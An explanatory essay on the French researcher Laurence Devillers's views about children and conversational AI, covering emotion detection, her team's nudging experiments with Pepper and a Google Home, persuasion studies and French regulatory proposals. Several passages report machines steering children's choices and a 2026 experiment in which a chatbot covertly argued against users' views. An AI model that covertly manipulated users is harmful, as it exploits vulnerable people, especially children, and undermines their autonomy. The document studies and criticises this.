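# Laurence Devillers on children, education and conversational AI

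## Who is Laurence Devillers, and what does she say a talking machine is?

Laurence Devillers (born 1962) is a French computer scientist who studies how people and machines talk to each other, especially the emotion in their conversations. She is professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University and a researcher at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, where she heads the HUMAAINE chair, a research programme on emotional interaction between humans and machines and its ethics. According to *Laurence Devillers*, an online profile from Polytechnique Insights, she also chairs the Blaise Pascal Foundation, which brings mathematics and computer science to the general public, and has written four books for general readers.

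Laurence Devillers worked on speech recognition before she studied emotion. Her 1992 doctoral thesis combined two techniques for recognising the sounds of speech: Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, and neural networks. In Sorbonne Université's *Laurence Devillers*, a portrait of her career, she recalls that these machines recognised what people said "without any linguistic knowledge". They did not understand the words, however close their performance came to a human's. She has said much the same about later machines. In the 1990s she built dialogue systems, some of them for the French railways. She began working on emotion in the voice in 2000, and on what systems do with the emotions they detect in 2016. Her work on ethics led her to join several committees, including the CNPEN, France's national pilot committee for digital ethics, which advised the prime minister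 on chatbots. The CNPEN's opinions are collective texts, so they are poor evidence of her own views.

Her first book for the public, *Des robots et des hommes* (2017), opens with a story set in 2025, in which a company delivers five talking humanoid robots to five people in Paris to relieve their isolation and watch over their health. According to Dolbeau-Bandin (2018), in *Laurence Devillers, Des robots et des hommes, mythes, fantasmes et réalité*, the message is that people should get to know such robots instead of fearing them. Devillers closes the book with eleven commandments for building them, which extend the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Devillers (2020), in *Les robots émotionnels*, says that machines that detect emotions can do a great deal of good in health care but can also manipulate the people they comfort. Devillers (2025), in *L'IA, ange ou démon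 ?*, calls AI a metaphysical revolution as well as a technical one, and its publisher describes a coming world in which chatbots become imaginary friends and guardian angels. The fourth book, whose title translates as *Living with AI*, came out in 2026.

### What she calls these machines

Devillers distinguished between automatons, robots and chatbots in a podcast discussion with the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron and the lawyer Ysens de France. The speakers mention the Covid lockdown and her book of March 2020, so they met in the summer of 2020, although the transcript, April's *Le robot, mon ami ?*, is dated 2018. A factory automaton, she said, runs through a fixed series of actions and makes no choices. A robot perceives its surroundings, reasons about them with whatever knowledge it has, and acts in three-dimensional space. A chatbot has no body and runs on a phone or computer. She began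 to define it as a program able to converse, then corrected herself and said that it interacts verbally, "because it does not converse".

Chatbots and voice assistants are conversational agents, programs that exchange speech or text with a person. A smart speaker, such as Google Home or Amazon's Alexa devices, is a loudspeaker with a microphone that runs a voice assistant. A companion robot is built to keep someone company or help them through social interaction. The emotional features of such machines come from affective computing, the field concerned with detecting, modelling and simulating human emotion. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard named the field in the 1990s.

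Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to a thing. In 2020, Devillers did not think that many people mistook machines for human beings. She spoke of projections that people want to make, like those of a small child who adores a teddy bear or a man who adores his car, but added that the new objects differ because they react and talk. Attachment here means a child's emotional bond with a machine that cannot return it. Dolbeau-Bandin's main complaint about the 2017 book was that it said too little about people's attachment to objects. A nudge is an indirect suggestion that steers a choice without forcing it, and Devillers's team has tried nudges by machines on primary-school children. AI literacy means understanding enough about how AI systems work, and whom they serve, to use them critically.

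### How a machine detects an emotion

Psychologists usually describe an emotion as having a felt side, a physiological side and an outward expression. A detector that works from a microphone or a camera measures only the expression, through the pitch, loudness and pace of a voice or the positions of points on a face.

The usual method is supervised learning. Jean Ponce, a professor of computer science at the École normale supérieure, described it at a round table where Devillers also spoke, in April's *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* (2018). People give a program many labelled examples, and it adjusts its internal parameters until it predicts the labels as well as it can. It then predicts labels for new examples. Ponce's labels were dog, cat and apple. For emotion, the examples are recordings of voices, faces or gestures, and the labels are words such as "anger" or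 "joy" that human listeners or viewers attached to them. The program learns correlations between patterns in the signal and the labels. A designer can then connect a label to a response, so that a robot produces a consoling sentence whenever its detector returns "sadness".

Ponce also said that all this depends on the new examples having the same statistical distribution as the old ones. That condition is hard to meet for emotions, because people hide or exaggerate what they feel, and manners differ between cultures. A detector trained on adult voices may not work on a six-year-old's. In 2020, after twenty years of work on the problem, Devillers said that the technology did not generalise and made many mistakes. She cited with approval researchers who asked what use a face-reading system could be if it was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

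Her main objection is that even an emotion detector that was never wrong would feel nothing. She made this point most concisely in a column for the newspaper *La Croix* on 12 May 2021, which appears again in Devillers (2023), *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative*, the handout for a lesson she gave to secondary-school pupils. She wrote that a machine decodes emotions mechanically, by recognising patterns that go with emotional states, and that decoding emotions is not the same as feeling them.

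The distinction between detecting an emotion and feeling one seems right, and accepting it does not require a theory of consciousness. A thermometer, for example, can measure a fever without having one. A machine's skill at detecting emotions is therefore no evidence that it feels them, but Devillers needs a further argument to show that it has no feelings.

### The argument from the body

The argument she offers is about bodies, and in the 2021 column it does two jobs.

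Devillers starts her argument with the fact that humans learn from very few examples. A baby builds up knowledge by exploring with its hands, by experiencing the smells, sounds and images of the real world, and by interacting with other people. Current AI, she wrote, leaves out the body's role in cognition. She contrasted human learning with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. It had been trained on billions of pieces of information from the internet, which it recombined on request.

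In the same column, Devillers argues that a machine has no sensory experience. Without a body or viscera, it has no hormones of desire and pleasure, and no intentions of its own. She draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose work ties emotion to the regulation of the living body, and on the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, from whom she takes the word *conatus*, the striving of a living thing to go on living. She had already used the word at the round table of March 2018, where she said that we are what we are because we have a body, and that nobody knows how to put a conatus into a machine. She concluded that a machine had no determination of its own, no consciousness and no emotions.

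If feeling depends on a living body with something at stake, then a chatbot on a telephone does not feel, however fluently it talks. The argument depends almost entirely on that premise. In the column, Devillers opposes "materialists" like Elon Musk, who, as she describes them, reduce thought to brain activity and conclude that a machine can model all of it. But a materialist could agree that the body matters and reply that engineers can model a body too. Devillers knows this, since in 2020 she mentioned colleagues who were trying to give a robot homeostasis, the self-regulation by which an organism keeps its internal state within bounds, with modelled pain and pleasure, so that the robot would have intentions. She treated this as one more imitation. She mostly asserts, rather than argues, that a sufficiently good imitation of a body would still lack feeling, and in the column she says cautiously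 that feeling is "difficult to model" because life is so much richer than the models. Her argument works well for the talking machines a child is likely to meet, but it is weaker as a claim about every machine that anyone might build.

She also compares talking machines to aeroplanes, both in the podcast and in the summary of *Les robots émotionnels*. Engineers build aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings, and nobody mistakes them for birds. Similarly, she says, they build machines that imitate without feeling, speak without understanding and reason without consciousness. But aeroplanes really do fly, so if reasoning is like flying, a machine might reason in its own way and do it very well. Feeling is different, at least on the ordinary view, because a machine could imitate it perfectly without feeling anything. The comparison therefore combines claims about what machines can do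 with claims about what they experience, and the two kinds of claim have held up quite differently since 2020.

### What has become of her claims about ability

In the 2017 book she wrote that robots equal or superior to humans were still a long way off. In March 2018 she said that AI could beat people at very narrow tasks, such as playing Go or finding details in medical scans. She called it "weak" AI, meaning that it was not conscious, but acknowledged that nobody knew what would come later. By the summer of 2020 she was less guarded, saying that conversational agents understood nothing of what people told them, and that the machine would in no way become creative or acquire functions that an engineer had not planned. Its intelligence, she said, came from the humans who had made it. In the 2021 column she wrote that GPT-3 gave mechanical answers, without being able to "abstract and reason".

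The remark about GPT-3 describes one system at one time, so later systems cannot refute it. The remark about creativity was a forecast, and it has failed, because AI has since proved major conjectures. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", November 2026).

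Alpöge's part in the work does little to save the forecast, because he guided the approach only up to a point. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude could not have copied the proof from the internet, since mathematicians had looked for one without success since 1859. Finding it took abstraction and reasoning in any sense that an observer could test. The proof also counts against what the 2021 column says about learning, insofar as Devillers meant that a system without hands and senses would not reach abstract thought. Her observation that babies learn from far fewer examples still stands.

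One can reasonably hold that real creativity needs an intention or an experience behind it, but this turns the claim about ability into a claim about inner life, which no theorem could count against. These results don't affect that claim, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be no more a sign of joy or loneliness than a correct label on a sad voice. Anyone who wants to dispute that machines feel nothing has to dispute the premise about the body.

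In 2020 Devillers thought people could learn to catch a machine out by leading it on until it said something incongruous. Like the forecast, this advice is now dated. It worked because the machines were poor, and a child who relies on it now will catch fewer and fewer of them.

There is little sign that she has retracted these claims. According to the organisers of a lesson she gave in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, she told pupils that a machine has no body, intentions or emotions, and that it only copies knowledge and simulates feelings. The publisher's summary of her 2025 book, *Living with AI*, doesn't correct the older claims, but its emphasis has shifted to questions that don't depend on the machine being stupid. It is mostly about the place chatbots will take in people's lives, including what information they will have about their users and how they will change the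 way people create, believe and love.

Her latest public statement is an interview that the French parliamentary channel Public Sénat published on 4 December 2026, two weeks after the Riemann proof. She gave a general warning that without guardrails "we are heading for major risks", which Jourdin (2026) used as the headline, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*. The programme raised the questions of whether AI can escape its creators, whether machines will soon be more intelligent than people, and who will hold power in a world that AI dominates. In 2018 she had reassured her audience that most researchers thought the singularity, the moment when machines overtake humans, was not at all certain. Her call for guardrails is consistent with her 2021 column, in which she told people to stop playing sorcerer's apprentice with tools whose results even their designers could not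 justify.

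## What did her experiment with primary-school children show?

In June 2019 Devillers's team had children at a French primary school talk with a robot, a smart speaker or a person, each of which made indirect suggestions meant to steer their choices. The two machines influenced the children more than the person did. When her team later tried something similar with adults, the person had more influence than the machines.

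The school experiment was part of "Bad Nudge, Bad Robot?", a project dating from 2018 in which Devillers and her fellow speech researchers worked with economists at what is now Paris-Saclay University. RITM, the economists' laboratory, says on its website that they started the project because conversational agents like Google Home could become a means of influencing people and were "neither regulated nor evaluated and very obscure". The researchers planned to have a talking robot nudge people from more and less vulnerable groups and to develop ways of measuring the effect.

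The idea of the nudge comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. Their 2008 definition also requires a nudge to leave people's economic incentives much as they were and to be easy and cheap to avoid. It doesn't require the nudge to benefit the person who receives it. In *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions*, Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues (2022) give automatic enrolment in a good pension scheme as an example of a nudge "for good", and a very quick online checkout, which serves the shop, as an example of one "for evil".

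### The school experiment

Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues (2020) describe the protocol in *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*. The participants were 91 French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 from one private primary school. The team compared the children's conversations with a Google Home it had adapted, a human, and Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics.

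The children played a game about social preferences. Economists use such games to find out how much people care about what others get, usually by letting them decide how to share something. The team wanted to know how much each kind of partner could influence the children's decisions.

A person probably operated the machines in secret. For a later study with adults, *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*, Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024) used a scripted "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person secretly operates a machine that seems to act alone. Their set-up was inspired by the one at the school.

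After the sessions, the researchers transcribed the conversations by hand. They labelled each child's emotion, understanding and interest, along with outbursts such as laughter and the register of the child's language. They then tried to detect these states automatically from the way the children spoke, regardless of the words. They eventually wanted to build a system that would adapt its nudges to each person. Researchers who worry about manipulative machines have a reason to build one, because it is hard to measure what a personalised nudge can do without a machine that produces them. The paper's first author later wrote a doctoral thesis about such an agent, *Nudges in human-machine interaction* (2023).

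In the first results, both the speaker and the robot nudged the children more effectively than the human did. The same four researchers presented a second, shorter paper, *Children as Candidates to Verbal Nudging in a Human-robot Experiment*, in October 2020.

The team has stated this result with varying confidence over the years. In the summary of her research chair published by ANR, the French national research agency, Devillers calls the school study a "pre-experiment" but says it shows that a machine is more efficient at nudging than adults. The 2024 paper, which she co-wrote, calls the results preliminary. Both statements give the direction of the difference but not its size. The size matters because a speaker that changes the choice of one more child in fifty than an adult would is much less of a concern for parents than one that changes the choice of half the children.

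### Fast thinking and the pizza

In the 2020 podcast that April transcribed, Devillers explained why nudges work by saying that people make some decisions very quickly, by intuition (system 1), and others by reasoning about the whole situation (system 2). She credited the idea to economists. Tisseron added a note to the transcript saying that the theory is Daniel Kahneman's, and that Kahneman was a psychologist, although his Nobel prize was in economics. Devillers also warned that the scheme was a caricature, since she considers the research field wide open.

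She said that talking machines act on both systems and force people to go fast. When a machine says something, the person answers at once without checking whether it was true. Speech suits this because the listener can't reread a sentence as they could on a screen.

Devillers gave the example of telling her Google Home that she would like a pizza. The speaker might order it from a merchant that may have paid to get the order, which she described as manipulation.

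This looks like a nudge, since the customer is free to name another pizzeria and gets the one that takes no effort. But slow thinking would hardly help, because a customer could deliberate at length and still not know who had paid whom. The problem in the pizza example is a hidden commercial interest, which is easier to overlook in haste.

Fast thinking also doesn't explain why the machines at the school influenced the children more than the human did, since the human's suggestions reached them just as quickly. In the same discussion, Tisseron said that people know a machine isn't alive but still take it into their circle of relationships, and may then feel too familiar with it to be critical of what it suggests. That could explain the influence of a speaker that has been in the kitchen for two years, but it works less well for a child who has just met Pepper.

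### The same question put to adults

The 2024 study recruited 98 French speakers from people who attend cultural events at a Paris association. It tested whether a robot, a smart speaker or a human could change what they said about seven ecological habits. The robot, Pepper, and the smart speaker, a Google Home, spoke with the same synthetic voice. The human, one of three women from the research team, read the same script aloud.

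A session with Pepper generally began with a written survey, in which the participant rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt each habit. They might give 4 to buying an electric car, for example. They then went into a room with the robot, where two members of the team looked after the equipment. Pepper made small talk about their day and asked them to make some imaginary choices, such as whether to spend 100 euros on a week's groceries at a supermarket or go to a more expensive local market.

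Pepper then tried to nudge the participants. It told those in the discouraging group that making electric cars pollutes as much as making petrol cars, and that the batteries need rare metals that are hard to recycle. It told those in the encouraging group that electric cars don't use fossil fuels and cost at least 25 per cent less to maintain. Then it asked for the rating again. If the rating of a participant in the discouraging group fell from 4 to 2, the nudge had apparently caused the drop. Quiz questions in between distracted the participants from the purpose of the experiment. At the end Pepper asked about other imaginary choices, such as whether to leave empty bottles beside the rubbish bins after a party or carry them to a distant glass bin.

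The team used a standard statistical test to compare the ratings before and after the nudges. The table gives the p-values, each of which is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the nudges had no effect. The team counted values up to 0.05 as significant.

| Habit | Human | Smart speaker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French or imported green beans | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |
| Plant proteins instead of meat | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
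| Tote bags | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Home-made cleaning products | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Electric car | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Electric scooter | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| Train instead of plane | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The human thus changed the answers on four questions and each machine on two. Kalashnikova and colleagues conclude that people change their opinions on more questions with a human than with a device. They suggest that participants felt freer to discuss their differences with a person, or that people trust machines less and so reject their ideas more easily.

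Counting significant results is a weak way to rank the robot, the speaker and the human, because it doesn't test them against each other. With twenty-one tests, about one should fall below 0.05 by chance. The usual strict correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0024, at which the robot's result on green beans and the speaker's on scooters remain significant but none of the human's do. The groups were also unequal in size, which affects the p-values. Every child heard a nudge before giving a second rating, so some of the change may come from answering aloud to someone after answering on paper.

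An earlier round in December 2021, with 49 participants and five habits, had suggested that a machine could influence people as much as a human could. Across the team's studies, machines have variously had more influence than the human, about the same influence, and less.

The 2024 results are more useful for judging what kind of nudge works. Eight of the fourteen nudges appealed to emotion, for example by describing whales with stomachs full of plastic or telling participants that they were already among the most responsible citizens. Four of the eight had a significant effect, compared with one of the six that gave people facts to think about. This somewhat supports Devillers's emphasis on fast thinking, although no habit had both an emotional and a factual nudge pushing in the same direction, and some habits are easier to change than others.

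### Why the children might have differed

Other research gives some support to the idea that children trust machines and adults don't. Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports an experiment in which 43 children aged 7 to 9 each sat alone at a table with three small humanoid robots and answered visual questions. The children tended to go along with the robots, and the researchers called their paper "Children conform, adults resist". Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, in *Children Comply with a Robot's Indirect Requests*, also found that children generally did what a robot indirectly asked of them during a lesson. The type of embodiment made no significant difference, which fits the finding that a speaker without a face or arms could also nudge the schoolchildren in Devillers's experiment.

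Even so, the contrast between Devillers's own studies can't show that age is the reason. The children made decisions in a game, while the adults rated their willingness to change how they shop and travel. Adults have had years to form habits around eating meat and travelling by train, but children have no established habits in a game invented for an experiment.

Age is also a difficulty within the school study. If the groups were equal, about thirty children talked with each kind of partner, or roughly five of each age. Devillers (2020) writes in *From traditional man-machine interfaces to empathic machines* that a mature empathy with a sense of reciprocity, from which children build ideas of morality and justice, develops between the ages of 8 and 12. A game about social preferences measures something close to that, so a group with a few more six-year-olds might have behaved differently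 whichever kind of partner they talked with.

Another possible explanation is novelty, since a humanoid robot that comes to school to play is more exciting than an adult with some questions. In the 2024 study, participants who changed their ratings sounded more interested during the nudges than those who didn't. People who met Pepper started out more interested than people who met a human, but had lost that extra interest by the time the nudges began. If children are also easier to nudge when they are interested, Pepper's advantage at the school could have come from their excitement, and it might have disappeared by the third visit. Novelty is a less obvious explanation for the smart speaker's success at the school, because the adults in the 2024 study sounded more irritated with it during the nudges than with Pepper or the human, unless the children still found smart speakers exciting in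 2019.

If a hidden person did operate the machines, the experiment measured how children respond to something that looks and sounds like a machine, not what the products of 2019 could do by themselves. Devillers is strict about this distinction elsewhere. In the 2020 podcast, she interrupted Tisseron when he mentioned the US army's bomb-disposal robots to say that they were remotely operated objects, not robots. Remote control isn't a flaw in a study of influence, since the child's reaction is real either way. But a hidden operator who can hear the child may unintentionally add to the machine's influence, for instance through the timing of a suggestion.

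All the children went to the same private school, and their families may have differed from others in income or in how many gadgets they owned. The human in the experiment was not necessarily someone whose opinion mattered to the child, so doing better than that person does not imply doing better than a parent or a best friend.

A short game also can't show whether Pepper's influence on how a child shares lasts. Nor does the experiment offer evidence about attachment, because people regularly follow suggestions from strangers without forming a bond with them. In the December 2020 article, Devillers asked for long-term studies of how people and machines adapt to each other. She wrote there, about as strongly as the evidence allowed, that a robot able to adjust to its owner could "probably" lead that person to make certain choices rather than others.

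### Persuasive machines in 2026

The machines in these experiments followed a script, so they could not find a better argument when the first one failed, as current AI systems can. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The 2024 ranking of humans above machines therefore looks out of date, at least where the machine can choose its own words.

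Such a system wouldn't necessarily be three times as good as an adult at steering a six-year-old. Skill at argument helps less when the listener can't follow the argument, and a young child may care more about who is speaking than about the reasons. The child could be harder to persuade than an adult, or much easier.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) comes closer to what worries Devillers, because it tested hidden persuasion over a long period. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

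This is fairly reassuring about slow, hidden influence on adults, but the participants already had a view on the policy before the chatbot tried to change it. A seven-year-old who asks a speaker which game to play or which snack is best often has no view yet, and the speaker's answer may be the first the child hears.

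## What risks does she see for children, and what limits does she want?

Devillers worries most about manipulation, and she thinks adults are vulnerable to it as well as children. She has said less about emotional dependence and isolation, which French committees now stress as dangers for minors. She asks mainly for limits on manufacturers. In 2020 she agreed that smart speakers were not for children under three, or even under six, but it is unclear whether she wants a legal age limit or a ban.

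### Manipulation

Devillers thinks conversational AI can manipulate people because speech hurries the listener and because the company behind it has something to gain. In the 2020 podcast that April transcribed, she tied the problem to the commercial aims of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, and complained that nobody looks into what such companies do with people's data. She was talking about users in general. She was still suspicious of the companies' motives in DirectIndustry's 2025 interview, *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*, whose title quotes her.

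Tisseron, the psychiatrist in the podcast, brought children into the argument about data. He said that children play with a smart speaker and tell it things their parents might prefer to keep private. In *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024), COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, connects such disclosures with attachment. Users who trust a machine may tell it about their health and feelings, and they become less wary of being steered by it. If that is right, attachment makes manipulation easier, so a child's fondness for a talking toy matters even if it does no harm in itself.

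### Confusion or familiarity?

Tisseron wrote the "3-6-9-12" rule, which advises French parents on screens according to a child's age. When he met Devillers in 2020, he had just published a book on what he called the insidious hold of talking machines. He said people readily credit a machine with more ability than it has. If it has eyes, they look into them as though expecting something, and a voice strengthens the illusion. Owners of smart speakers try to catch them out with trick questions, find they aren't very clever, and look forward to the next model. He thought children and old people needed particular care.

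He also described American soldiers who had grown attached to their bomb-disposal machines. Some became depressed when a machine was damaged, and some wanted the same one back, with the same serial number, whatever the repair cost. The machines had no voice and looked like boxes on tracks.

Devillers answered that frightening stories fascinate everyone and make people forget what the machines can do, which at the time was "not much". She had watched many people use the machines, including care home residents, people with disabilities and younger people, and had seen little confusion between the machines and human beings. She thought it urgent to let the public try them so that people would stop being afraid.

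Tisseron accepted that people don't mistake the machines for humans. He thought people judge the things around them in two ways. They judge whether a thing has goals of its own, and they get this right about machines because they know a programmer is behind them. But they also decide, quickly and intuitively, whether to admit something to their circle of relationships, and for him the danger was the uncritical familiarity that follows. When the host mentioned Siri, Devillers said "we are already there". Tisseron thought not quite yet, since people mostly gave their phones simple commands, but he expected them to talk a great deal with chatbots within a few years.

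Devillers and Tisseron agreed about more than their tone suggests, but they disagreed about whether knowing that a machine is a machine protects anybody. Devillers found the lack of confusion reassuring, while Tisseron thought it left the real problem untouched. COMETS later took a position close to Tisseron's, that even users who know they are dealing with a machine tend to become attached to it. The school experiment also supports Tisseron, because the children followed the machines' suggestions and nothing indicates that they mistook a loudspeaker for a person. They had only just encountered the machines, so influence doesn't seem to require familiarity either.

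Part of Devillers's reassurance, that the systems were not intelligent enough to take people in, no longer holds.

### Attachment, dependence and isolation

Devillers says people become attached to machines through projection, as a child does to a teddy bear. According to COMETS, designers add to this with a machine that adapts to its user, simulates sympathy and is presented as able to read emotions. It is always available, compliments the user and nearly always agrees. Someone used to such a companion might find human friends disappointing, and the committee fears that users will therefore become dependent and withdraw from other people.

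COMETS considers withdrawal especially harmful for children and adolescents, who develop through close relationships with the people around them. It also expects physical robots to encourage less intimacy than virtual ones, because they move around in a shared space. This difference matters when applying Devillers's research to teenagers, because her team studied a humanoid robot and a smart speaker, and a chatbot on a phone in a bedroom is much more private than either.

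She has been more hopeful than the committee about isolation, as the story that opens her 2017 book suggests. In 2020 Tisseron described an Alexa advertisement in which children spend the day with a smart speaker as their only companion and their father appears at bedtime. Devillers called it false advertising, which is about as close as she came in that discussion to saying that machines could isolate children. The publisher of her 2025 book, *L'IA, ange ou démon ?*, describes chatbots as imaginary friends, which makes the bond with them a central subject but isn't a claim about how it affects a child.

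In 2024 COMETS acknowledged that these products were too recent to provide clear, scientifically validated lessons. It presents the dangers mostly as questions, supported by individual cases such as the guilt some owners felt towards their Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s.

If a survey found more loneliness among teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend, the correlation could have at least three explanations. Talking to a chatbot may make young people lonelier. Lonely young people may turn to chatbots, which might even help them. Or something else, such as depression or moving to a new town, may lead to both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

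A commission set up by France's council on AI and digital technology (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, or CIANum) sounded more certain than COMETS in the report it delivered to President Macron on 10 November 2026. The official summary, *Protéger sans empêcher*, describes the risks to users as increasingly well documented. It lists emotional dependence among them, attributes it to flattery and excessive human likeness, and treats minors as particularly vulnerable because their brains are still developing. Devillers was not one of the commission's nine members, but the contents list of CIANum's full report calls emotional attachment a "one-sided projection", a description much like her own.

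According to the summary, 92 per cent of adolescents say they spend more time on these tools than they would like. This is closer to dependence than loneliness is, since it suggests trouble with self-control. But many people would say the same of television, and without a comparison it is hard to know how much of the trouble is specific to chatbots. To show that the machines cause harm, researchers would have to follow the same children for years, or compare children who were given a companion with children who were not. Devillers asked for long-term studies in 2020. In 2024, COMETS made a similar request for large studies in realistic settings, and for an observatory to collect data on how people use these machines.

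### Female voices

Devillers briefly raised stereotypes in the podcast. She said that about 80 per cent of coders are men and that they have made machines that speak with women's voices. She did not describe the resulting biases or single out children. Tisseron agreed that the public should hear about the risk.

The worry is presumably that people who spend years giving orders to an obedient female voice will come to associate women with obedience. Children would be the obvious group to study because they are still learning what to expect of men and women. The sex of the coders only partly explains the choice of a female voice, since a company with a balanced staff might choose the same voice if customers liked it better. COMETS points to this commercial motive when it says some research uses gender stereotypes to make people accept machines more readily.

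### What robots can do for autistic children

Devillers does not oppose all robots for children. In her 2017 book, as Dolbeau-Bandin summarises it, she credits robots with therapeutic effects on autistic children and presents them as assistants that do not replace people. COMETS gives the examples of the robots Kaspar and QT, which their makers describe as therapeutic toys. It adds that social robots might also help people learn or overcome shyness when speaking in public.

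COMETS attributes such benefits to the same features that worry it, because a robot that adapts to emotions and appears to sympathise may hold a child's attention when a simpler machine would not. The same design can therefore help one child and make another dependent, and the setting matters a great deal. A therapist can use a robot for an hour with a definite aim and then put it away, but a companion sold in a toyshop has no such limits, and its maker may profit from every extra hour of use.

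### What she asks of manufacturers

Devillers wants people to know when they are talking to a machine. In 2020 she praised a Californian law on conversational agents, asked why Europe had no equivalent, and said she and others were pushing for one. The law is narrower than she suggested, since it covers bots that hide what they are to sell something or influence a vote. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a more general duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

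Her view that people rarely mistake machines for humans weakens the case for disclosure, which would then solve a rare problem. Disclosure is more useful today, when a synthetic voice can pass for a person on the telephone. But it does little about familiarity, since a child who is told every day that the speaker is a machine may still confide in it.

According to COMETS, her book *Les robots émotionnels* proposes more than disclosure for machines programmed to change people's behaviour, for example to make someone drink less or exercise more. The manufacturer would have to tell users about this programming, obtain their consent and let them withdraw it at any time. If the user is vulnerable, the manufacturer would also have to make sure that the machine respects the person's dignity and autonomy. Elsewhere in its opinion, COMETS attributes nearly the same wording to the reports of ethics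 committees, so these ideas may not be hers alone.

Consent works much better for an adult who wants to stop smoking than for a child. A six-year-old can't give informed consent to persuasion, and if the parents consent instead, they are again responsible for protecting the child. Some parents would happily accept a robot that nags about brushing teeth. The rule about vulnerable people suits children better, but an auditor would need a much more exact test than "dignity and autonomy".

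She also wants manufacturers to be open about what their machines can do, where the data go and who makes money from them. In 2020 she said that no law regulated these systems or provided for auditing them. She thought it would be hard to legislate for everything and expected codes of good practice to fill some of the gaps, partly because start-ups move faster than lawmakers. In her view, ethics comes before law and involves experimenting to find where the red lines should go. She called giving robots legal personality a terrible idea.

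In Sorbonne Université's portrait of her, Devillers says she is "not looking to regulate" but to prepare the ground for good practice. Her warning about guardrails, which Jourdin reported in December 2026, sounds firmer, but a guardrail could be either a technical standard or a law.

The CNPEN, the national committee to which she belonged, was more specific about children. COMETS summarises the committee's 2021 opinion on conversational agents and its 2023 opinion on generative AI together. In that summary, the committee asks public authorities to regulate chatbots in children's toys, chatbots that imitate the dead and chatbots presented as guardian angels. The French verb, *encadrer*, means to put a framework around something, which is weaker than banning it. COMETS does not identify who drafted the 2021 opinion, so she may not have written the recommendation about toys, though her committee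 agreed on it.

### Age limits and bans

Devillers has clearly supported only one age limit, and it came from Tisseron. In 2020 he said that smart speakers are not for children under three, and that he thought they were not for children under six either. She replied "Of course" and added that the two of them completely agreed.

Tisseron gave the reasons. Children acquire a theory of mind, the understanding that others have thoughts of their own, only at around four and a half, yet Google and Amazon were promoting speakers for the very young. He said that in one campaign Amazon told parents worried about screens to buy a smart speaker instead. He considered speakers at least as dangerous as screens for small children, because they collect so much data. He thought the worst case was a programme on a screen that invites a child to talk to a speaker, which turns the child into an interface between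 two machines. If anything, his point about theory of mind supports a limit higher than five, since a child has to understand a lot about other minds before suspecting that a friendly voice might be trying to sell something.

Tisseron wanted to warn parents at once, without waiting for committees or laws. Devillers said she opposed a state in which experts make rules for everyone, but she also opposed leaving the matter to parents by telling them that education was their job. She said everybody had to respond "in this jungle", and she hoped for an intelligent middle way combining law, ethics and public culture.

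That leaves open who would keep a four-year-old from using the speaker in the kitchen. The whole family shares the device, so a minimum age for buyers wouldn't stop children from talking to it. Either the parents would have to unplug it, or the manufacturer would have to make it refuse to answer small children, which would mean analysing voices closely enough to guess a user's age. Devillers also doesn't seem to treat six as an absolute limit for research, because her team had let five-year-olds talk to a Google Home the year before, though a short supervised session is different from living with one.

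French politicians have since gone further. In *Chatbots, jouets connectés*, Loupia (2026) quotes Macron as saying that if certain uses of AI put children at risk, "we must ban" them. Three weeks later, according to Jonniaux (2026) in *Avant Noël, la France veut faire interdire les jouets IA*, France's high commissioner for children asked online platforms to suspend sales of AI toys, following 150 British and American associations.

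The November 2026 commission concentrated on design. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) lists 18 recommendations, including strict limits on flattery and human likeness and a multidisciplinary risk assessment before a system goes on sale to the general public. The commission also holds that the burden of protection should not fall on users or those around them, which goes further than what Devillers said about parents. CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview with the commission's co-chair Serena Villata, describes the report as calling for the removal of all emotional bias from these systems. Devillers's proposals are more permissive, because they allow a machine to influence people who know about it and consent. A strict version of the commission's rule might also apply to robots that help autistic children, unless lawmakers made an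 exception.

Whether Devillers favours a legal age limit or a ban for chatbots or AI toys is unclear. The 2020 podcast and the recommendations that COMETS takes from her book neither include such a measure nor rule one out. She dislikes rules made by experts, so she would probably hesitate over a general ban, but her ready agreement about the under-sixes suggests that she would accept a strict limit for the youngest. However, she made those remarks about much weaker machines.

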